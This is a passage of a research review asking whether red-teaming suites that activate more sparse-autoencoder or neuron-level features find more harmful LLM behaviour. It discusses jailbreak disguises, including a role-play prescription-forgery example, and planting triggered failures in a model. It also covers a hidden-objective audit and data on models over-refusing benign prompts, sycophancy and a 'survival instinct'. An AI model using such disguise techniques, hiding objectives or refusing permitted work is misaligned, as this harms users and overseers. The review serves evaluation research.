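A plausible list of gaps would mean little if any large dictionary, trained or not, contained interpretable features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by fixing parts of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. One standard measure they used was how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description. The fully trained autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.90, and the best partly random baseline scored almost as well. The results were also close when the researchers used single features to classify text and when they changed features to edit facts in the model's output.

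The best baseline was only partly random, however, because each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This allowed a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length, which is large compared with the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space. The encoder, which alone determines which features are active, was trained freely. The baseline with a random encoder is more relevant to coverage. Training could adjust only its activation thresholds and decoder, and only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7. Training therefore makes activation patterns more interpretable, though a random encoder already yields many features that a language model can describe.

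Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their baselines would also make a good control for coverage. A tester could compare two suites using the trained dictionary, then repeat the comparison using a dictionary with a random encoder. If the same suite scored higher by a similar margin, the trained features would have added little, and the difference between the suites might only reflect longer or more varied prompts.

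### Concepts without a feature

A concept that has no feature is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so even 100% coverage would not reveal that it was untested. For instance, a suite that covers 1,900 of 2,000 target features has 95% coverage. If the model also represents 500 relevant concepts that the dictionary lacks, and the suite tests none of them, it has tested 1,900 of 2,500 relevant concepts, or 76%.

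Korznikov and colleagues show how easily this could happen to rare concepts. They built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features to recover them. Four designs each explained 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and a top-$k$ autoencoder recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, since a feature that is almost never active contributes little to the reconstruction error. The percentages don't carry over to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. But autoencoders for language models are also trained to reduce reconstruction error, so they probably share the bias towards frequent features.

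Many dangerous requests are rare in general text, so this bias matters for safety testing. Safe-SAIL, a 2025 project, addresses it by looking for autoencoders that separate safety concepts well, and describes 1,758 safety-related features. Other researchers train autoencoders on text from a single domain, so that concepts rare in general text become common in the training data. Both approaches can supply a better list of targets, but someone has to name the domains first, so a harm nobody thought of is no more likely to have a feature than before.

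A dictionary can also lose information about a concept that the model represents well. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that autoencoders had lost information needed to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained on the model's ordinary activations generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of requests than classifiers that relied on the autoencoder. In the study described earlier, by contrast, the on-or-off states of features beat raw activations at classifying text. Which works better may depend on the task and on how far the test data differ from the training data. Harmful intent is the more relevant concept for a red-teaming suite, whose testers are looking for unfamiliar requests.

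Dead features are easier to avoid. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for every language model in its sample, at least one training configuration left no dead features.

### Do the findings carry over to other dictionaries?

Bohacek and colleagues knew of the work on unstable features and repeated their analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with the activations and autoencoder of Gemma 2 2B. The coverage scores were distributed similarly, and the features on which Llama did best and worst concerned similar themes. With both dictionaries, legal reasoning and programming code were among Llama's strengths. The individual features did not correspond one to one. For example, the closest Gemma equivalent of a Llama feature for explaining how long something takes was a broader feature for dates and number sequences. They describe the agreement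 as qualitative and consider that sufficient for finding gaps nobody had thought to look for.

The agreement is harder to see in the lists of missing features. For the same ten benchmarks, the Llama examples concern the assistant's limitations and regulatory compliance, while the Gemma examples include repeated symbols, programming syntax, academic citations and expressions of confusion. These are only a few entries from each list, and the full lists may have more in common. But a benchmark developer who worked from the printed examples would write quite different prompts depending on which dictionary they used.

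The scores stayed stable when the researchers dropped 20% of the test items, but they used the same dictionary throughout, so this isn't evidence for or against their choice of dictionary.

In *Less is Enough*, which covered the Llama, Mistral and Qwen model families, data written for features missing according to one model's dictionary also helped in training models from the other families. A list of gaps can therefore be useful beyond the model that produced it. The dictionaries need not agree for this to happen, since new and relevant examples could help several models even if each model's dictionary would have listed different gaps.

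### Uses that survive these doubts

Feature coverage is still useful for suggesting what to test next. If an uncovered feature turns out to be a false gap, because of absorption or low sensitivity, the tester loses only the time it takes to search the suite or write one more prompt. Another dictionary would have made different suggestions, but that matters little for this purpose. Using several dictionaries would give the tester more suggestions, and subjects that appear as gaps in most of them should be tested first. Training extra dictionaries is practical for small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

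Comparing two suites is reasonable if both are measured with the same dictionary, pooling, threshold and number of tokens. Feature splitting can still favour one suite, because subjects that are split into more features count for more. A small difference in coverage therefore means little unless it recurs with dictionaries trained with other seeds and sizes. Counting groups of similar features would reduce this problem, and requiring several prompts per feature would make the result less sensitive to wording.

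A coverage percentage alone does not measure how complete the testing is. The 99.74% that *Qwen-Scope* reports is a share of the safety features that a judge model selected from one dictionary at one layer, and another training run could have changed both the list and the total. For the same reason, a model with 90% coverage has not necessarily been tested more thoroughly than one with 80%. When testers already know that a concept matters, they can write prompts for it directly, or train a classifier on the model's ordinary activations to check whether their prompts express it, even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

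## Do test suites that activate more features find more harmful behaviour?

Nobody appears to have run test suites with different feature coverage on the same model and counted the harmful behaviours each suite exposes. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether neuron coverage reveals errors, but the nearest evidence for autoencoder features comes from experiments with training data and from benchmark scores.

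Coverage can help a suite find a harmful behaviour only if three conditions hold. The dictionary must contain a feature for whatever triggers the behaviour, some prompt in the suite must activate that feature, and the same prompt must make the model misbehave. The chance of finding a behaviour in this way is a product:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{has a feature}) \times P(\text{activated} \mid \text{has a feature}) \times P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{activated})$$

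The number of harmful behaviours a suite finds depends on how many have features in the dictionary, how many of those features the suite activates, and how often activating a feature exposes the behaviour. Feature coverage measures only the second. Suppose a model has 100 harmful behaviours and the dictionary has features for 70 of them. If a suite activates 60 of those features and 40% of these activations expose the behaviour, the tester finds 24 behaviours. Activating all 70 features would raise the total only to 28. The tester could find the 30 behaviours without features only by luck.

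### Do harmful behaviours have features?

There is fairly good evidence that dictionaries contain features for harmful text. The Qwen Team looked for features of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B that were active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. They classified a new text as toxic if any of the selected features was active on any token. In English, ten or fewer features from a single layer were enough for an F1 score above 0.90 on 1,000 new texts, half of them toxic. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) The same features did much worse on Arabic and Chinese texts, and especially on Amharic ones. A suite that covers safety features chosen from English text may therefore reveal little about requests in Amharic.

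Harmful behaviour differs from harmful text, though, because a model can give dangerous advice in polite language to a polite user. The Qwen Team, following Lindsey and colleagues (2025), holds that a model already represents harmful content before safety training, and that the training then links this concept to refusal. If so, a model may give a harmful answer because the link fails for some wordings of a request. The feature for the concept could be active both on wordings the model refuses and on those it answers, so activating it once would not show a tester whether the link is reliable.

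Some behaviours may not correspond to any single feature. *Less is Enough* reports that training three models on data generated for missing features in mathematics and programming improved their scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 0 to 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The paper suggests that multi-step reasoning depends on processes spread over several layers, which a dictionary for one layer does not capture. The same might be true of misleading a user over a long conversation.

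The same researchers counted the toxicity features that three models activated. Mistral activated the most, and Qwen2 activated the fewest of the features that GPT-4o-mini had rated as clearly toxic. The researchers attribute the differences to the strength of each model's safety training, but the differences could also arise because each model has its own dictionary. The comparison also does not include how often each model gave harmful answers.

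### When activation does not expose a failure

A feature can contribute to a failure and still be active on many inputs where nothing goes wrong. The Qwen Team studied endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck producing the same text. They found features whose activation rose sharply between a token's first appearance and its last repetition. Amplifying these features made normal replies repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in replies prone to it. The same features were also strongly active when a user asked the model to repeat an instruction and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. A tester who counts the features activated during replies could therefore cover the repetition features with one such question and never see the model get stuck.

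Another of the team's examples is unexpected code-switching, where a model inserts text in an unrequested language. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B inserted Chinese this way on 0.96% of the test prompts. A tester who saw that the Chinese-language feature had not been activated would naturally write a prompt in Chinese. That prompt would activate the feature but could not reveal the failure, because a Chinese reply would be correct. Even with suitable prompts in other languages, a tester would need about 311 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

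The same thing could happen with harmful requests. In the Qwen safety pipeline, each target feature has a direct request and a disguised one, and either is enough to cover it. If the model refuses the direct request but answers the disguised one, a suite with only direct requests would have full coverage and still miss the failure.

A disguise often works because it combines two things that are harmless separately. For example, a model might refuse to forge a prescription and might play the part of a pharmacist without any trouble, but forge the prescription when a user asks for it as part of the role-play. A suite with one prompt about forgery and another about playing a pharmacist covers both features and finds nothing. Covering every pair of features is not practical, because a dictionary of 65,536 features contains

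$$\frac{65{,}536 \times 65{,}535}{2} \approx 2.1 \text{ billion}$$

pairs. If a tester counts 50 active features at the last token, each prompt covers 1,225 pairs. Covering all the pairs would take at least 1.75 million prompts, even if no pair ever occurred twice. A tester could instead combine, say, 200 dangerous subjects with 50 kinds of disguise. That gives a manageable 10,000 pairs, but only of subjects and disguises that somebody has thought of.

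### Many features or many prompts per feature?

There is still a theoretical case for coverage. Suppose a tester can run 300 prompts, and 10% of the target features have an associated failure. Each suitable prompt is an independent attempt to expose the failure. The table compares how many failures the tester should expect to find by spreading the prompts across many features or by concentrating them on a few.

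| Chance that one prompt exposes the failure | 300 features, one prompt each | 100 features, three prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Spreading the prompts across features finds more failures because a second prompt on the same feature is wasted if the first has already exposed the failure. When failures are rare, few prompts are wasted and the advantage almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that failures are equally likely for every feature. Red-teamers usually have some idea where a model is weak, and after finding one failure they may find more by writing similar prompts than by moving on to an uncovered feature.

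### Coverage of training data and toxicity detection

*Less is Enough* measthe feature coverage of training data rather than of a test suite, and reports a correlation of 0.95 between that coverage and performance on toxicity detection. The researchers trained a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B on different synthetic datasets, then tested each version on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user requests of which 7.33% are toxic. They scored each version by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the classifier ranks toxic requests above the others. On a 100-point scale, random ranking would score about 7.

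The correlations for the other tasks were lower but still substantial.

| Task | Correlation with coverage | Correlation by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Judging helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering towards or away from sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering towards or away from a survival instinct | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The datasets were generated by different methods, so they probably differ in more than coverage. In an experiment that isolates coverage better, the researchers wrote examples for 30%, 60% or 100% of the missing toxicity features and trained only the classifier's final layer. Its score rose from 45.60 to 46.62 and then to 49.12, with standard deviations of about half a point. Each feature had one example, so covering more features also meant using more data. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment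 with 200 examples at every level. Performance still rose with coverage, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

Writing examples to activate specific features helped even when those features were chosen at random. When the researchers trained more of the model, examples for random features raised the score from a baseline of 38.97 to 50.61, about half the improvement from examples for missing features, which raised it to 62.60. The random features did not have to be relevant to toxicity, so the 12-point difference combines the benefit of choosing relevant features with the benefit of choosing missing ones.

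The tests with deliberate annotation errors, described earlier, fit the same pattern. Across the original run and four runs with errors, lower coverage always came with a lower classifier score, from 62.60 at 81.8% coverage down to 58.85 at 70.6%. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is smaller than the original score's standard deviation, so this ordering could be a coincidence.

These results support using feature coverage to choose training data. They are weaker evidence about testing, because a training example helps by teaching the classifier to recognise similar text, whereas a test prompt helps only if it provokes a failure. The sycophancy result looks closer to harmful behaviour, but it measures how far the researchers could push a model towards or away from agreeing with users by changing its activations, not how often the model agreed on its own. It also rests on only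 five missing features, and at 30% coverage the average score was 6 with a standard deviation of 28.

### Safety training with feature-driven data

*Qwen-Scope* comes closer to measuring harmful behaviour, because the Qwen Team tested whether the trained model answered harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions and different amounts of safety data, then tested it on harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

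| Safety data added to the general instructions | ASR | RR | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 WildJailbreak examples | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 WildJailbreak examples | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 WildJailbreak examples | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 WildJailbreak examples | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 WildJailbreak and 4,000 random synthetic examples | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
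| 4,000 WildJailbreak and 4,000 feature-driven examples | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

RR appears to be the share of benign prompts that the model refused. In all seven rows,

$$\text{Accuracy} = 100 - \frac{\text{ASR} + \text{RR}}{2}$$

which is what would follow if accuracy gave equal weight to answering benign prompts and refusing harmful ones.

Replacing random synthetic examples with feature-driven ones raised accuracy by 5.75 points. RR fell from 36.0 to 20.5, which added 7.75 points, and attack success rose from 20.0 to 24.0, which subtracted 2. The whole improvement therefore came from refusing fewer benign prompts, while the model answered slightly more harmful requests. The comparison with 8,000 natural examples has the same pattern.

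The rise in attack success could easily be chance, but the drop in refusals of benign prompts probably isn't. Every ASR and RR figure in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. If so, the model answered 48 harmful requests instead of 40 and refused 41 benign prompts instead of 72. Regenerating the data with Gemini 3 Flash gave very similar results, so the improvement does not seem to depend on which model wrote the examples.

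The team reasonably counts unnecessary refusals as failures. But training data that activated nearly every target safety feature did not make the model refuse more harmful requests than randomly written safety data did. The result suggests that feature-driven prompts might be good at finding excessive caution, since a harmless question that activates a safety feature is the sort an overcautious model would refuse. The team could have tested this directly by running both sets of synthetic prompts on the model before training it on them, and counting the failures.

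### Features on which a model does badly

Bohacek and colleagues looked for model weaknesses by scoring performance on each feature with the weighted average given earlier. For Llama 3.1 8B across ten benchmarks, the lowest-scoring features included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and one for keeping professional boundaries while offering help, as well as features for dates, cooking times, palindromes and addition. The highest-scoring features included stepping through sequences in programming and expressing a commitment to help. The researchers regard the agreement with known weaknesses, such as sycophancy, as support for the method.

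The low score on the polite rejection feature shows only that Llama did badly on benchmark questions that activated it, whatever those questions were about. It does not show that Llama complied with inappropriate requests, which the ten benchmarks are not designed to test.

Question difficulty can also produce such a result, even when the model has no weakness specific to the feature. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones. A feature with 80% of its activation on hard questions would score 42%, and one with 20% of its activation there would score 78%, even if neither was related to the errors. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound. A possible correction is to compare features only among questions that are equally difficult for other models.

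Bohacek and colleagues count a feature as a weakness, or "model gap", if its average performance is below the same tiny cut-off that they use for missing features. Taken as printed, this means the model must fail almost every question that activates the feature, which is most likely when few questions do. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a feature active on one question has a 40% chance of being a gap, and a feature active on five has a 1% chance. The list of model gaps, which has more than 8,000 entries for Llama, may therefore consist largely of features that the benchmarks hardly tested.

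The researchers also removed 100 questions closely associated with the 100 worst-performing features, and the median performance score rose by 1.3%. Removing questions associated with the best-performing features lowered it by 0.6%. These changes are almost inevitable, because removing questions on which the model did badly raises an average. Only new questions could provide evidence that the features predict failures.

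### Comparison with red-teaming tools

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their model gaps with results from garak, an open red-teaming tool that sends prepared prompts to a model and checks the replies. They selected 11 of garak's 33 categories by hand and left out jailbreaks, which their method does not analyse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, matched each category to features. They made a similar comparison with AutoDetect, a tool that uses language models to write and grade tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

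| Tool and tested model | Categories compared | Weak according to the tool | Of these, also flagged by features | All categories flagged by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma 2 2B | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

The researchers emphasise that the feature method flagged every weakness that garak found. But it flagged nearly every category, so it could hardly have missed many. Picking nine of the 11 garak categories at random would give a 51% chance of including all three on which Llama was weak. In the AutoDetect comparison for Llama, the only category that the feature method did not flag was one that AutoDetect had found weak.

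Bohacek and colleagues count the additional categories as gaps that the other tools missed. These categories could equally be false alarms, and only further tests of the model could settle the question. A category could count as a gap even when some of its matched features were not gaps. With thousands of gaps in the dictionary, most categories are likely to include at least one gap.

Features can also help find harmful behaviour without any measure of coverage. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of investigators try to discover it, partly by examining autoencoder features. In such an audit, investigators look at which features are active in suspicious contexts and form a hypothesis about the model. One revealing feature may be enough, even if many others are never activated. A successful audit is evidence that the dictionary represents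 something about the behaviour, but it does not show that a test suite with higher coverage would have provoked that behaviour.

### Why suites must be the same size

Coverage and the number of failures found both tend to rise with the number of prompts, so comparing suites of different sizes could show a strong correlation between them even if features were irrelevant. For example, if each prompt has a 1% chance of activating any given target feature and, independently, a 0.2% chance of exposing a particular failure, a larger suite is more likely to do both.

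| Prompts in the suite | Expected coverage | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 45.2% |

Coverage and the chance of finding the failure rise together across the three suites. But among suites of 100 prompts, those with higher coverage would find the failure no more often than the rest.

Software researchers have found this problem with code coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured a suite's effectiveness by how many small artificial errors, called mutants, it detected. A summary under the same title on the software research website It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) quotes their conclusions. The correlation between coverage and effectiveness was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but typically fell to between low and moderate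 when they controlled for it. The number of tests was itself a good predictor of effectiveness.

Later work shows that the effect of suite size depends on the kind of tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models and found little evidence that size was a major confounder. Coverage was informative when the models wrote tests from correct code to catch errors that later changes might introduce, but unreliable when the code already contained the bug the tests were meant to find. Red-teamers are usually in the second situation, because the model they test already has whatever harmful behaviours they are looking for.

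Some coverage measures do predict failures among test suites of the same size. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how many of the requirements in a code-writing prompt the tests address. Suites with higher coverage detected more faults than others of equal size. The study concerns faults in programs, so it does not show that suites with higher feature coverage would find more harmful answers.

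### A decisive experiment

An open model with published dictionaries would be enough for a direct test of feature coverage. Because every suite can be a subset of one large pool of prompts, the researchers would need to run the model on the pool only once. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose the target features, pooling method and threshold before looking at any failures.
2. Collect about 20,000 prompts from red-teaming sets, ordinary use and feature-driven synthesis. Run each one several times.
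3. Have people or a judge model identify harmful replies without seeing the feature activations, and group the replies into distinct behaviours.
4. Draw many suites of 200 prompts with low, average and high coverage. Match them for total tokens, mix of subjects and share of harmful requests.
5. Count the distinct behaviours that each suite finds, then repeat the analysis with other dictionaries.

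The suites need the same share of harmful requests, because a suite with more of them would probably activate more safety features and provoke more harmful answers for that reason alone. Counting distinct behaviours means that repeats of the same one don't raise the total. A suite whose 200 prompts provoke the same harmful answer 60 times has an attack success rate of 30%, but it has found fewer harmful behaviours than a suite that provokes six different harmful answers.

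*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of code written by language models, is a useful template. The researchers sampled tests until a suite reached the coverage of the whole pool, and repeated this 100 times for each fault and each coverage criterion. They recorded separately whether a suite triggered a fault and whether it detected one. This distinction matters because, in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, tests written to increase code coverage triggered roughly three times as many faults but detected only 18% to 24% of all faults. For a language model, the equivalent of a triggered but undetected fault is a dangerous answer that the judge mistakes for a safe one, so people would have to check a sample of the replies that the judge accepted.

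The experiment should include both planted and natural failures. To plant a failure, researchers could train a copy of the model to misbehave when a prompt mentions a certain subject, combines two subjects or contains an unusual phrase. They would then know how many planted failures there were. To find out why a suite missed one, they could check whether any feature distinguished the trigger from similar text, whether the suite activated that feature, and whether the model misbehaved when the feature was active.

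Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on a narrow trigger could give the model an unusually distinct representation of it. The training might also change the model so much that the published dictionary no longer fits. Software testers have a similar worry that mutants may not represent real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) took up this question in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* because the full set of faults in a real program is usually unknowable. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Papadakis and colleagues in which the relationship between detecting mutants and detecting real faults largely disappeared after controlling for suite size. A result that held only for planted failures would therefore not be enough to answer the question for natural ones.

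Researchers should choose the target features without using the failures that will be counted at the end. If they included forgery features because they already knew that the model helps with forgery, a high-coverage suite would find that failure because of their prior knowledge. To avoid this, one team could choose the features while another, working separately, planted or collected the failures.

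The effect of coverage could then come from a regression such as

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{suite } s \text{ finds behaviour } b) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s) + u_b$$

where $u_b$ allows some behaviours to be easier to find than others. A positive $\beta$ would mean that suites with higher coverage find more at the same size. The researchers should estimate it for dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes, with a random-encoder dictionary as the control. Neuron coverage and embedding diversity, measured on the same suites, would show whether a simpler measure does as well.

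Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a method for judging how well a set of test goals represents a particular fault. This method, probabilistic coupling, could also help explain why coverage succeeded or failed. A version for features would compare prompts that activate a given feature with other prompts, measuring how often each group exposes a behaviour. If 2% of the prompts that activate the forged-documents feature lead to a forged document, compared with 1.8% of other harmful prompts, covering that feature hardly improves the tester's chances of finding the behaviour.

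Finally, the experiment would need many different behaviours. A simple comparison needs about 385 independent trials for each kind of suite to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from finding 50% of behaviours to finding 60%. Repeated suites aimed at the same behaviour are not independent trials. A study with ten planted failures could measure precisely how coverage affects the detection of those ten but provide little evidence about others.

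## What have tests of other internal coverage measures found?

No one has yet run that experiment with autoencoder features, but researchers have asked similar questions about other ways of counting activity inside a language model. Some counted neurons, and one group counted a small number of directions related to safety. Their results are indirect evidence about feature coverage, because they tested the same idea with different units.

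### Neuron coverage and jailbreaks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, studied how neuron coverage responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it would normally refuse. They required that coverage hardly rise when a test suite gains paraphrases of its own prompts, that it rise clearly when the suite gains jailbreaks, and that both results hold across models. They started with 1,500 everyday questions and instructions, added 500 prompts of one kind at a time, and computed five neuron-based criteria at the last token of each prompt in four open models.

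Basic neuron coverage distinguished jailbreaks from paraphrases well in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On average, adding paraphrases raised it by 3.2% and adding jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%. A criterion that counts distinct patterns of highly active neurons distinguished them poorly. Almost every prompt produced a new pattern, so adding 500 prompts of either kind raised coverage by about a third.

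Jailbreaks could raise coverage because the model misbehaves or just because their wording is unusual. The results for Pythia-12B suggest that wording matters a lot. The model has no safety training, and so no trained refusals to get around, yet jailbreaks raised its neuron coverage by 24.1%, the largest increase of the four models. The same harmful requests without the jailbreak wording raised it by only 7.5%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates and instructions may explain such results in models without safety training.

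The outcome also depends on which layers and tokens the tester counts. When jailbreaks replaced 500 of the everyday prompts, neuron coverage rose by an average of 10.7% in the attention layers but fell by 0.5% in the feed-forward layers. Counting over the reply's tokens did not help. In the three larger models, the difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank as the researchers moved from the last token of the prompt to later tokens of the reply.

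### How RACC replaces neurons with safety directions

*RACC* (short for representation-aware coverage criteria, and called RACA in its first version) builds on this work. The tester begins with a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over a benchmark's categories of harm. The model processes each prompt, and the tester records an activation vector $h(x)$ at a middle layer. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these vectors differ most. RACC keeps the top 64 and gives any prompt $x$ a score on each direction $v_j$:

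$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average vector of the calibration set. The researchers do this at four layers and average the resulting coverage.

Because every calibration prompt is harmful, the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones. For one model, the prompts that scored highest on the first direction were about fake news and manipulated reviews. The top prompts were about homemade weapons for the fourth direction and self-harm for the ninth.

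RACC computes coverage from the scores using six criteria, three for single directions and three for combinations. It calls its directions "features", but they do not come from an autoencoder.

| Criterion | What counts as covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | A direction on which some prompt scores above 5 | 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | A direction that is one of the two strongest for some prompt | 64 |
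| Feature intensity coverage | One of ten intervals of a direction's scores, if some prompt falls in it | 640 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | A cluster of calibration prompts that is the nearest one to some test prompt | 32 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | A pair of directions on which the same prompt scores above 2.5 | 2,016 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | A cluster with some test prompt assigned to it but far from its centre | 32 |

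The intensity criterion counts very weak activity as coverage. A prompt whose activity is at the bottom of every direction's range still covers one interval in ten. In the paper's case study, the prompt that added the most coverage under this criterion was at the bottom of the range on all 64 directions.

### RACC on controlled suites

RACC keeps the requirements about paraphrases and jailbreaks and adds that benign prompts should not raise coverage. The added requirement makes sense for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it means that harmless questions used to test whether the model refuses too much don't count toward coverage.

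The researchers took a suite of harmful requests and added the same number of prompts of one kind at a time. More harmful requests from the same benchmark were the control. Jailbreaks should raise coverage more than the control does, and paraphrases and benign prompts should raise it less. The table gives the average change for three chat models of about 7 billion parameters on two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The RACC figures are averages over its six criteria, and the neuron figures are averages over five neuron-level criteria.

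| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests (control) | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Benign prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC's averages are in the required order on both benchmarks. Coverage under the neuron criteria rises most with benign prompts, probably because these differ most from the rest of the suite. Basic neuron coverage contributes almost nothing to the neuron averages because the starting suite already activated 99% to 100% of neurons at the chosen threshold.

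The result for jailbreaks is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper reports the SorryBench test on Vicuna, one of the three models, in four places with the same default settings. Averaged over the six criteria, jailbreaks exceeded the control by 4.4, 0.3 and 0.01 percentage points in three of those places and fell below it by 3.0 points in the fourth.

That fourth result comes from a check of 36 parameter settings on Vicuna, covering both benchmarks. Jailbreaks raised coverage less than the control in 29 settings, more in four and equally in three, although the accompanying text states that they consistently raised it more. Benign prompts raised it less than the control in 31 settings. The evidence that harmless prompts add little to RACC coverage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that jailbreaks have a special effect on it. Individual harmless prompts can still score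 highly, and the one that added most to pairwise coverage in the case study was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

RACC's average coverage also rises with variety. Among suites of 100 harmful prompts, it was 21% higher with five categories of harm than with two, and 52% higher with ten. The neuron average changed by −4% and +1% in the same comparisons.

### Choosing which tests to run

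A tester with more candidate prompts than time could use coverage to decide which to run first. The RACC paper tested this on pools in which half the prompts were new harmful requests and the rest were paraphrases or benign. It ranked batches by how much each would add to the coverage of a fixed starting suite. On SorryBench, the top half of the batches contained 74.7% of the new harmful requests when ranked by single-direction coverage and 25.3% when ranked by neuron coverage. A random half would be expected to contain 50%.

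On this benchmark, neuron coverage separates the two groups as well as RACC does, but it gives higher ranks to the prompts that the researchers wanted to discard. Reversing its ranking would also have captured 74.7%.

A further experiment comes closer to testing whether coverage helps find failures, rather than just filter out harmless and repeated prompts. It used a pool of attempted jailbreaks, 70% of which had failed. The top half by single-direction coverage contained an average of 114 successful attempts and covered 38 of SorryBench's 44 categories. The top half by neuron coverage contained 89 and covered 33. The paper also scores how early the successes appear in each ranking, on a scale where a random order would score about 0.5. RACC's single-direction criteria scored 0.70 and the neuron criteria 0.56.

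This is the best evidence so far that an internal coverage measure can help a tester find more harmful answers with the same number of prompts. But the calibration prompts came, by design, from every category of the same benchmark, so the experiment does not show how RACC would do with a kind of harm it was not calibrated on.

### Does neuron coverage respond to errors or to variety?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the effect of an error on coverage from the effect of adding a new input. For tasks such as classifying news stories, they took 5,000 texts that a model labelled correctly and made small changes to spelling or wording. Some changes made the model's answer wrong, and others left it right. If coverage detects errors, adding the texts the model got wrong should raise it more than adding the changed texts it still got right.

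Across seven criteria and three types of transformer, the network design behind current language models, erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones. (This figure is from the study's stated finding, but the calculation just before it gives 0.28%.) Summed over all configurations, coverage rose by 2.757 with noisy inputs and 2.849 with erroneous ones, so noise produced about 97% as large an increase. These errors were misclassifications rather than harmful answers, but the same problem could affect a safety test.

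Basic neuron coverage in decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama, was a partial exception. At the strictest threshold, it rose by 4.1 percentage points with errors and 1.9 with noise. At the loosest threshold, it rose by 0.2 points with either. A strict threshold may therefore preserve some information about errors that a loose one loses.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with suites made of slight variations on a small subset of them. Coverage ranked the suites correctly in 26 of 33 configurations for classification. The study reports 44 of 56 when text-generation tasks are included, though its tables contain only 55 cases. Coverage was also higher for suites with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33 configurations. For example, it was higher for 5,000 texts from two categories than for 5,000 from one.

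The last experiment used coverage to guide the creation of new inputs. Random changes to existing texts produced 1,589 misclassified inputs out of 10,000. When the researchers kept changed texts that raised coverage on any of three neuron criteria and changed them further, they got 2,045. Guidance from basic neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, which is close enough to the random result to be chance. The gain from using all three criteria, 4.56 percentage points, matches the abstract, but the introduction's figure of 3.35% does not match any of the reported results.

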